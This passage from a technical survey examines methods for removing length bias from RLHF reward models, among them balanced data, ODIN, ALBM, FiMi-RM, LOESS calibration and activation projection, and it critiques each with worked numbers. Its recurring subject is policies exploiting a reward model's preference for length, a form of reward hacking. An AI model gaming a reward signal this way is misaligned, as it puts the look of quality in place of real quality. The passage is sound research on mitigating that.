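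Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed by the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Only low-confidence pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

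Balancing removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD, and it lowered accuracy on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing and worse than the length heuristic, which gets 55.7%, so it had learned almost nothing apart from length. Random pairing kept or slightly raised accuracy and cut the correlation by a third to a half.

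Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO with these reward models. The next table gives the average length of the resulting answers and how often simulated judges preferred them to answers from standard PPO.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (standard PPO) | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Length-balanced | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
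| Random pairs added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
| Only low-confidence pairs | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

On Stack, the balanced reward model lost 8 points of accuracy, but training with it produced better answers than training with the ordinary one, according to judges who probably favor length. The answers were also shorter than those from before PPO, which averaged 203 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack's technical questions give a reward model other easy features to learn. On RLCD, random pairing lowered the correlation with length but produced longer answers than standard PPO did, so a weaker correlation on an audit set doesn't guarantee shorter outputs. None of these experiments checked whether the answers were correct.

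Balancing works much like a length penalty whose size depends on the data. Suppose that in one bin the longer answer won 300 pairs and lost 100. Keeping only 100 of the 300 wins divides the odds that the longer answer wins by three for every kind of pair in the bin. If people would choose a longer, more complete answer 73% of the time, they choose it about 48% of the time in the balanced data. The factor of three includes pairs that longer answers won because they were better, and balancing doesn't separate those from pairs they won because of length alone.

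### Why removing the correlation removes quality

The same thing happens in methods that make the reward model's scores uncorrelated with length. Suppose again that a score is an answer's true quality plus a bonus of b points per token. The slope of the best-fitting straight line through a set of scores, plotted against length, is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{score}, \text{length})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})} = b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{length})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})}.$$

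The last term is the part of the slope that comes from quality. The table uses the five answers from the earlier example, except the padded B.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality | Score | Score minus 0.85 per 100 tokens | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C: wrong, long | 300 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.75 | 0 |
| D: wrong, short | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0 |
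| E: correct, more complete | 300 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Long average minus short average | 200 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted slope is 0.85 points per 100 tokens, the same penalty that was too high in the length-penalty example. Subtracting it makes the scores uncorrelated with length, but it also halves E's lead over A and puts the long wrong answer C half a point below D, which is equally wrong. The resulting reward model has a length bias of −0.25 points per 100 tokens.

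A reward model trained for zero correlation with length could reach it without subtracting anything, by ignoring whatever makes long answers better. The last column, which scores only correctness, has zero correlation with length. It has no length bias, since padding A wouldn't change A's score, but it gives E no credit for completeness. Only the quality column is exactly right, and it fails the zero-correlation test because its long answers average half a point more than its short ones.

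How much a real reward model loses from decorrelation depends on how strongly quality and length are related in its data. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 finding from GRPO training with rubrics, which are checklists that a judge applies to each answer. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. If a rubric's items are worth having, these longer answers are more complete in the way answer E is, and decorrelation would remove part of the reward for that completeness.

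*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same, which is a better target than making scores neutral to length overall. Most preference data doesn't record correctness, so the methods below mostly use decorrelating reward from length as a proxy.

### A second expert that absorbs the bias

Shen and colleagues train two scorers together and throw one away. The main expert is an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters. The other, the bias-only expert, has 560 million, and its job is to learn length. During training the method combines the two as a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the probabilities given by several models. If p is the main expert's probability that one answer beats another and q is the bias-only expert's, the combined probability is

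$$\frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

When both probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry model, combining them this way is the same as adding the two experts' scores before comparing the answers. Training adjusts both experts to make the recorded winners likely under the combined probability. PPO then uses only the main expert's score.

The bias-only expert changes how much the main expert learns from each pair. Suppose the bias-only expert gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning and the main expert is undecided at 50%, so the combined probability is 80%. If the longer answer did win, the prediction was off by only 20 percentage points, and the pair has little effect on the main expert. If the shorter answer won, the prediction was off by 80 points, and the pair pushes the main expert hard to find some reason other than length. Length-regularized DPO reweights pairs in a similar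 way, but it requires the developer to choose the penalty per token, while the bias-only expert is a small network that learns the effect of length from the data.

This depends on the bias-only expert learning little besides length, which the loss doesn't require. Shen and colleagues encourage it indirectly. They use a small model with a higher learning rate, which tends to pick up simple patterns, and add random noise to the numbers that represent each token, which blurs the text's meaning but leaves its length intact. Their figures suggest that this wasn't enough. When they varied the size of the experts from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7%, and at each size it was within a point of the main expert's. A model that scored responses only by length wouldn't improve by 10 points as it grew, so the bias-only expert was probably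 learning about content as well. Any quality it accounts for weakens the training signal for the main expert to learn that quality.

With the product and the noise, the main expert's accuracy on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues was 67.5%, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary reward model. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. In PPO runs that started from the Alpaca model, average length rose from 513 before training to 689 with the ordinary reward model and 586 with the main expert. These lengths are probably in characters, because the limit was 512 tokens. Human raters preferred the new model's answers to ordinary PPO's 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and GPT-4 preferred them 59.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces length bias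 but may not eliminate it, and that they had only a limited number of human judgments. They did not test factual correctness.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarizes a 2024 finding that ensembles of ordinary reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the individual models often share systematic errors. Reward models fitted to the same preference pairs are very likely to share a length bias, so combining them isn't a substitute for training a model to separate length from quality.

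### Two heads on one reward model

*ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, builds the second scorer into the reward model. The final layer outputs a quality reward r^Q and a length reward r^L for each answer, and training combines three losses.

The first is the usual preference loss, applied to the sum of the two rewards:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^Q(y_w) + r^L(y_w) - r^Q(y_l) - r^L(y_l)\big).$$

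The next loss pushes length information into one head and out of the other:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{length}),$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. Its lowest possible value is −1, when the length reward tracks length perfectly and the quality reward has no correlation with it. The absolute value means that a quality reward that favors short answers costs as much as one that favors long ones.

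The last loss is the absolute value of the dot product between the two heads' weights. It is zero when the heads use perpendicular directions in the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Setting all of the quality head's weights to zero could also make both added losses low, so the method fixes the scale of the weights to prevent this. After training, the developer discards the length reward and optimizes the language model on r^Q.

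If an answer's completeness helps predict which answer wins and also correlates with length, the summed reward still has to reflect completeness to fit the labels, but the quality head is not allowed to represent it in a form that correlates with length. The length head can represent it most easily, and the developer then discards that head.

On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, ODIN's accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary reward model, and its scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.03). The paper calls this loss of accuracy insignificant, given that the longer answer won 66% of the test pairs. But comparing ODIN's accuracy on pairs the longer answer won with its accuracy on pairs the shorter answer won shows that it kept much of the preference for length.

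| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN picks the longer answer in 82.4% of the pairs where the labelers preferred it, and in 54.6% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Overall, it picks the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the labelers.

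The score has no correlation with length but favors the longer answer in nearly three quarters of the pairs, probably because the batch mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens and another has answers of 500 and 550, and in each pair the longer answer scores 2 and the shorter one 1. The correlation across all four answers is only 0.11. Lowering both scores for the second prompt by 0.11 brings it to about zero without changing the preference loss, which depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. The longer answer still scores higher in both pairs. Correlating score and length among answers to the same prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did in their measurements, avoids this problem.

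Training with ODIN improved the policies. The experiments used PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax, with many settings, and compared the best GPT-4 scores that each reward model reached at a given answer length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best scores were always higher than those of the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight college students, who were asked to consider brevity among other things, also preferred the ODIN policies' answers when the lengths were similar, by a margin that grew with length.

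ODIN is one of the few methods here with any test of correctness. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the starting model scored 32.7%, the ordinary policy 33.9% and the ODIN policy 34.6%, with answers of about 230 tokens from both policies. Scores on three other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a point of the starting model's. These results show that ODIN did not damage the model's existing knowledge, but they don't measure whether the reward model scores a short correct answer above a long wrong one.

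### Making the score independent of length

A correlation of zero rules out a straight-line relation between length and score, but scores could still be highest for medium lengths or vary more among long answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask for full statistical independence, meaning that scores should have the same distribution at every length.

Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, a condition from causal statistics. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if an answer would get the same score had its length been different and everything unaffected by length stayed the same. Testing this directly requires pairs such as A and its padded version B, which are hard to make, so the researchers look for a condition they can check in ordinary data. They use a diagram of how prompts, answers, length and labels affect one another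 to derive that an invariant score must be independent of length. They acknowledge that a score can be independent of length and still not be counterfactually invariant.

To enforce independence, the method sorts answers into M bins by length and penalizes differences between the bins:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It considers a large family of smooth functions of the score, finds the one whose average differs most between two bins, and squares that difference. If the bins have identical distributions, every function has the same average in both and the MMD is zero.

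The derivation of independence from invariance holds only if the parts of an answer that length doesn't affect are themselves unrelated to length. In the example with four answers, a score equal to true quality is invariant, because padding A leaves its quality at 1, but it isn't independent of length, because the long answers are better on average. The assumption is doubtful for ordinary preference data, since a writer who knows more about a subject will often write an answer that is both longer and more accurate.

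Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version that compares the bins separately among winners and among losers. This allows winners to be longer and score higher as a group, but still penalizes a reward model for scoring E above A when both are winners.

The length experiment used reward models trained on Alpaca data with Llama 3 8B, followed by PPO. At similar lengths, both versions reached higher win rates against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a larger λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. The paper shows these results only as plots, gives no accuracy figures for the length experiment, and does not test correctness.

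Wang and colleagues do measure correctness for a different bias. In their training data for a sentiment classifier, every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food, so the model could learn to treat the concept as a sign of a positive review. On Yelp reviews, the conditional version of the penalty raised accuracy from between 59% and 79% to at least 97%. On IMDB film reviews, it reduced the bias but lowered accuracy on reviews that mention the concept from about 74% to 58%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88%. They leave the reasons for future work. The choice of version apparently decided whether debiasing helped or hurt accuracy, and a developer who checked only the bias would have picked the wrong one for IMDB. Length should be a harder case than food, because length can affect the quality of a response, whereas mentioning food has no bearing on whether a review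 is positive.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier methods lose accuracy because they suppress length equally for every question. Someone who asks for a full explanation usually wants more text than someone who asks which chemical makes garlic taste sharp. Their method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's quality and length heads and its two added losses, and gives each head its own preference loss as well. It then adds a third head that reads only the prompt and produces a weight w(x). The final score is

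$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y).$$

Unlike ODIN, ALBM uses the length reward when it trains the language model, and weights it by how much length seems to matter for the prompt. The weight is near zero for a factual question and large for an open question, where a long answer earns more reward.

Bu and colleagues tested ALBM against balanced data and ODIN on WebGPT. They then ran PPO with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those from PPO with the ordinary reward model. Wins and losses don't add up to 100% because of ties. The language model's answers averaged 198 tokens before PPO.

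| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won | Answer length after PPO | Wins and losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

Balancing and ODIN each cut errors by about 25 points on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but added about as many on pairs where they preferred the longer one, which are more common. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection, and a rough calculation supports them. If people preferred the longer answer in about 56% of pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT, the ordinary reward model picks it about 73% of the time, ALBM about 59%, and balancing and ODIN about 48%. On OpenAssistant,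 however, ODIN's developers found that it picked the longer answer 73% of the time, compared with 66% for people, so there it corrected too little.

On WebGPT, balanced data gave 125-token answers, which lost much more often than they won in GPT-4o's comparisons. On Stack, shorter answers from balanced data won. WebGPT pairs seem to teach a reward model little besides length, so balancing them may have left nothing worth optimizing.

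ALBM had the best accuracy and the best record against the ordinary reward model, although its margin of 1 point in accuracy is small. Its third head is trained on the same preference labels as the rest of the model, so it learns how much people's choices depended on length for each type of prompt, whatever the cause. If annotators skimmed the answers to difficult questions and chose the longer one, ALBM would give length a large weight on those questions and treat the bias as a legitimate preference. Bu and colleagues also use misleading names for the two kinds of pair, "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral". They seem to have divided the pairs by whether the winner or the loser was longer, not by the type of question.

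A better test of adaptation used posts from Reddit forums on cooking, academia and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened the winners and shortened the losers, then did the reverse, and took the difference in accuracy as a measure of reliance on length. The correlation between human ratings and length varied by forum, and ALBM's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than ODIN's did. But the study again uses human ratings as the standard and doesn't test correctness. Bu and colleagues also report that preliminary experiments didn't find length hacking in every model and dataset.

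### Fitting a curve to the bias

ODIN and the length penalty treat the length bonus as linear in length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* measures the shape of the bonus before correcting for it, using a three-stage method called FiMi-RM.

1. It trains an ordinary reward model and deliberately leaves the length bias in.
2. A small second network receives only the number of tokens in an answer and learns to predict the reward model's score. Its loss is the negative of the correlation between its prediction and the actual score, so it learns the curve that best tracks the scores using length alone.
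3. The reward model resumes training with the preference loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the curve's predictions. Every 8 steps, training switches between the two networks, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, and in some cases it dipped slightly for the longest answers. Subtracting a straight line from a curve like this corrects too little where the bias is strong and penalizes long answers that weren't getting any extra bonus. Suppose the length bonus is 0.5 points at 50 tokens and 1 point at 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The best straight line through these points has a slope of about 0.15 points per 100 tokens. Among equally good answers, subtracting it leaves a 100-token answer 0.42 points above a 50-token one and puts a 300-token answer 0.3 points below the 100-token one.

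However, the curve describes the average score at each length, and that average partly reflects quality. If 20-token answers are usually incomplete and 100-token answers usually aren't, part of the steep rise reflects better quality. A flexible curve can follow the relation between quality and length more closely than a line can, so it can also remove more of the score differences that reflect quality.

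The study compared the methods on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where the longer answer won 58% of the test pairs. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. The column for picking the longer answer is calculated from the accuracies beside it.

| Reward model | Accuracy | When the longer answer won | When the shorter answer won | Picks the longer answer | Best-of-8: length-controlled win rate, tokens | DPO: length-controlled win rate, tokens |
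|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 68.3%, 148 | 58.6%, 254 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% | 69.2%, 144 | 57.7%, 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 71.4%, 115 | 58.9%, 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 72.6%, 125 | 62.2%, 174 |

FiMi-RM picks the longer answer about as often as people did, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Its accuracy fell 7 points on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. The paper argues that this drop doesn't mean the model lost ability, since a reward model that only counted tokens would score 100% on those pairs. That is a fair point about the metric, but some of those longer answers were better, and accuracy on preference labels can't show which of the better ones the reward model stopped recognizing.

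The win rates compare each model with its version before preference training. For DPO, the reward models relabeled 8,000 pairs, and the language model trained on the new labels. The DPO model trained with FiMi-RM wrote answers about 30% shorter than the one trained with the ordinary reward model and had a higher raw win rate (67.3% against 61.7%), so the gain doesn't depend on AlpacaEval's length correction. With Gemma 2 9B the pattern was the same, though FiMi-RM led ODIN by only 1.5 points under DPO. FiMi-RM also came first on MT-Bench and IFEval. IFEval objectively checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, but not whether they are true, and every method scored low on it (19.0% for FiMi-RM, 17.4% for the ordinary reward model).

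### Newer methods and pairs made to order

Reward scores are still hard to decorrelate from length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs with no explicit preference for length, and the ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a separate benchmark. The paper's method reduced this to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. Most of the correlation remained, although it's unclear how much of it was bias. The paper also reports that reducing length bias didn't compromise the resulting PPO models' abilities on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Because the correlation changed so little, that is weak evidence about how a stronger correction would affect those abilities.

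Another approach is to train the reward model on examples in which longer answers are not always better. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026), generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity, and add them to the training data. Crome, a 2025 method that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* describes, also uses altered answers to teach the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style.

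In the running example, this means teaching the reward model from the pair A and B that the padding is worth nothing, and from the pair E and A that the added content is worth a point. The method doesn't decorrelate reward from length, so the reward model can still score longer answers higher when they deserve it. A bonus of 0.6 per 100 tokens would fit the second kind of pair but not the first.

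The main weakness of this method is that whoever writes the pairs may add more than padding when lengthening an answer, as with the rewrites in Reber and colleagues' measurements. If the longer answer contains a useful extra fact but the training data treats it as padding, the reward model learns to give no credit for that fact. *One Bias After Another* avoids this problem in its tests by using mathematics questions, because a solution can shrink to a bare result or grow to several hundred words and remain correct. Training on such questions would give reliable pairs, but a reward model might learn to ignore length only in mathematics.

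## Correcting a reward model after it has been trained

A developer who downloads a trained reward model may lack the preference pairs and computing power to retrain it. Post-hoc corrections are useful here because they leave the model's weights unchanged. They adjust either its scores or its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. Unlike methods that separate length from quality during training, they usually work without preference labels.

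### Subtracting a curve from the scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of the score the answer deserves and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they plot the scores of many answers against their lengths and draw a smooth curve through the points. The corrected score is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(|y|),$$

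where r̂(|y|) is the height of the curve at the answer's length, which they count in characters.

The curve comes from local regression (LOESS). To find its height at 1,000 characters, the method takes a fixed fraction of the answers, those closest to that length, and fits a straight line to them, giving closer answers more weight. If D is the distance to the farthest answer in the group, an answer at distance d gets a weight of

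$$\left(1 - (d/D)^3\right)^3.$$

With D = 400, an answer 200 characters away has a weight of 0.67 and one 360 characters away has a weight of 0.02. At 1,000 characters, the curve has the same height as the line. The method then refits the curve three times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from it, so that a few odd scores don't bend it. Correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

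The method makes the strong assumption that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. In the five-answer example, longer answers are better, so subtracting the curve would overcorrect by as much as subtracting the straight line of 0.85 points per 100 tokens did.

Huang and colleagues recognize that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. They therefore multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it, so γ = 0.5 removes half of the length trend. Choosing γ well requires knowing how much of the trend is bias, which the developer doesn't know.

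*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) turns a critic, a model that scores answers during training, into a reward. The critic scored longer answers lower, and most of this trend reflected a real drop in accuracy. From the shortest tenth of answers to those at the length limit, its average score fell from 0.88 to 0.13, and accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.92 to 0.14. The paper then tested four strengths of length correction in training. Answers became 35.2% shorter with no correction and 33.6% longer with full correction, a nearly equal shift in the opposite direction. The two intermediate strengths changed length by −4.2% and +12.8%.

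#### The gain on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues tested the curve on RewardBench, a benchmark with 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer. They corrected the scores of 33 reward models and measured the change in benchmark score, which averages accuracy over four categories. For comparison, they tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character and a simpler version of the curve that averages the scores of answers with similar lengths.

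| Correction | Average gain (points) | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | 2.18 | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Average of similar lengths | 2.29 | 8.34 | 2.73 |
| LOESS | 2.93 | 9.01 | 1.03 |
| Length penalty, then LOESS | 3.11 | 9.22 | 1.02 |

The 3.11-point gain that the paper emphasizes comes from combining LOESS with a length penalty. LOESS's advantage over the linear length penalty is also smaller than the table suggests, because a length penalty gained 2.75 points after Huang and colleagues put every reward model's scores on the same scale.

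RewardBench also favors short answers. A rule that always picks the shorter answer gets 60% of the pairs right, and 90% in the category of hard chat questions. Any correction that lowers the scores of long answers will therefore tend to raise accuracy, even if it goes too far. The average gain was highest at γ = 1.4, where the method subtracts more than the whole trend. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the ideal correlation with length on this benchmark is slightly negative. But the longer answer is better in only a minority of pairs, so the average could rise even if accuracy on those pairs fell.

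#### Ranking 184 language models

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a marked length bias to score the answers of 184 language models to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They ranked the language models by their win rates against AlpacaEval's baseline, before and after the LOESS correction. After the correction, prompting for shorter or longer answers changed the win rates much less. The variation across such prompts fell from 21–38%, depending on the reward model, to 9–12%.

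They then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Against an Arena ranking that was also adjusted for length, the average rank correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.92, and the correlation rose for all eight reward models. Against the unadjusted ranking from August 2024, the average rose only from 0.886 to 0.895, and the correlation fell for two of the eight. The correction therefore brings a reward model's ranking closer to other length-adjusted rankings, but does much less to bring it closer to voters' choices.

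A fixed length penalty was less reliable than LOESS. The penalty lowered one reward model's correlation with the August ranking from 0.905 to 0.641, while LOESS lowered it only to 0.882. For another reward model, whose scores spanned hundreds of points, the penalty had no effect and LOESS raised the correlation from 0.839 to 0.854. LOESS fits a curve to each reward model's own scores, so its correction automatically has the right scale.

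#### Training on the corrected scores

The team also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers from a language model, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and the loser. The table shows results averaged over four combinations of two language models and two reward models.

| Scores used to choose the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | Average of eight benchmarks |
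|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 35.4% | 1,744 | 63.2 |
| Uncorrected | 52.2% | 2,328 | 58.9 |
| Length penalty | 58.0% | 1,726 | 60.4 |
| LOESS | 60.5% | 1,826 | 60.7 |

The eight benchmarks, which include mathematics and science questions with known answers, are a better check for lost quality than RewardBench. DPO lowered the average benchmark score in every case, but by less with corrected reward scores than with uncorrected ones. LOESS beat the simple penalty by only 0.3 points. These benchmarks don't test whether a long explanation still gets credit for being complete.

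### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* changes what happens inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, the reward model has summarized the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. The method collects these vectors for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and subtracts one average from the other:

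$$\mathbf{p} = \text{normalize}\big(\text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{verbose}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{concise}})\big).$$

The result is a direction that points from concise toward verbose, scaled to length 1. For every new answer, the method then removes the part of h that lies along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The reward model computes its score from h′ instead of h. If its last step multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the corrected score is

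$$r' = r - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}),$$

where w is the list of weights. The quantity p·h is how verbose the answer looks to the reward model, and w·p is how many points the reward model gives per unit of apparent verbosity. Suppose w·p is 0.4, and answer A has a p·h of 2 while its padded version B has one of 5. A loses 0.8 points and B loses 2.0, so both end at 0.8, as they should. If the complete answer E also has a p·h of 5, it ends at 1.8 and keeps its full one-point lead over A. But if the direction also picks up some completeness, so that E has a p·h of 6, the lead shrinks to 0.6.

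If w·p is negative, the reward model penalizes verbosity, and the same formula removes the penalty, so a developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias.

#### Long correct answers against short wrong ones

The study tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then had the model rewrite each correct solution to be two or three times longer with the same final answer. These rewrites averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the correction.

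| Reward model | Concise correct: before | After | Verbose correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older reward model had the classic length bias. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it scored the correct solution higher 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The correction removed this preference for length, and the reward model then performed slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of pair.

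The four newer reward models, which were among the strongest available, had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose, so it preferred a short wrong solution in nearly half of the pairs where the correct one was long. The correction raised the second figure to 75.5% without lowering the first. The study attributes the bias to the curated preference data that developers used to stop these models from favoring verbose answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it compares finished models without varying their training data.

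The correction worked less well for Skywork-Llama, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the study ran. Its accuracy on verbose solutions rose by only 2.1 points, which isn't statistically significant. Skywork-Qwen 0.6B improved more, but a follow-up test found that the model's activations still partly separated verbose from concise answers after the method had removed one direction. A single direction therefore doesn't always contain everything a reward model represents about length.

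A small language model wrote the long versions, so some may contain new mistakes or confusing explanations that deserve a lower score. A 477-word solution to a grade-school problem may also deserve to rank below a 171-word one. But neither a confusing explanation nor extra length justifies ranking a solution that is still correct below a wrong one.

### What the projection costs

To check whether the correction had harmed the reward models, the study ran the corrected models on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The study describes the corrected models as non-inferior at a margin of 5 percentage points, which means a statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more.

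The margin is too wide for a pass to show much. It was set at about 5 points to match the spread among the top five reward models on the leaderboard, so a correction could drop the best one nearly to fifth place and still pass. A developer choosing between two reward models would care about a difference of 2 points. The measured loss was 0.8, so the correction probably wouldn't pass at a margin of 1.

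The individual results are more useful than the test. Two of the five reward models didn't lose accuracy. Skywork-Qwen 8B stayed at 85.4% and Skywork-Llama went from 89.4% to 89.5%. Skywork-Qwen 0.6B lost 0.8 points. DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but it was already close to guessing, since the benchmark usually involves picking the best of four answers. AllenAI-Llama's drop from 79.8% to 77.9% matters most because the correction helped this reward model most on GSM8K. The average gap between its scores for good and bad answers also shrank, from 2.81 to 2.49. The study interprets narrower gaps as a sign that the correction removed spurious differences, but they could also mean that it removed some real ones.

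A 2-point loss may be worth accepting to avoid ranking short wrong answers above long correct ones. But the GSM8K gain comes from pairs the researchers built to expose the bias, and few real comparisons involve a 477-word solution and a 184-word one.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, are more pessimistic about editing activations directly. They argue that a reward model mixes style and content so thoroughly that suppressing a difference in activations badly damages its performance. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown formatting, found the 10 features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero. On pairs where formatting favors the wrong answer, this raised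 accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

Their objection doesn't fit the RewardBench 2 results, where removing a direction did little harm to most reward models. One possible reason is that *One Bias After Another* edits only the last vector before the score, whereas Sun and colleagues edit early layers, which affect all later computation. Sun and colleagues suggest that their method could also handle verbosity. Length would be harder, though, because shortening an answer changes its words, while deleting Markdown symbols leaves them all in place.

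### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

The curve and the projection also differ in the kind of correlation that they remove. A researcher can pool the answers to many prompts and correlate score with length across all of them, or calculate the correlation among answers to the same prompt and average the results. The two are linked by the law of total covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}},$$

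where ℓ is length. The second term measures whether prompts with longer answers on average also have higher scores on average. It has no bearing on best-of-N, which compares only answers to one prompt. Preference training doesn't fix a reward model's average score for a prompt in the first place, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences.

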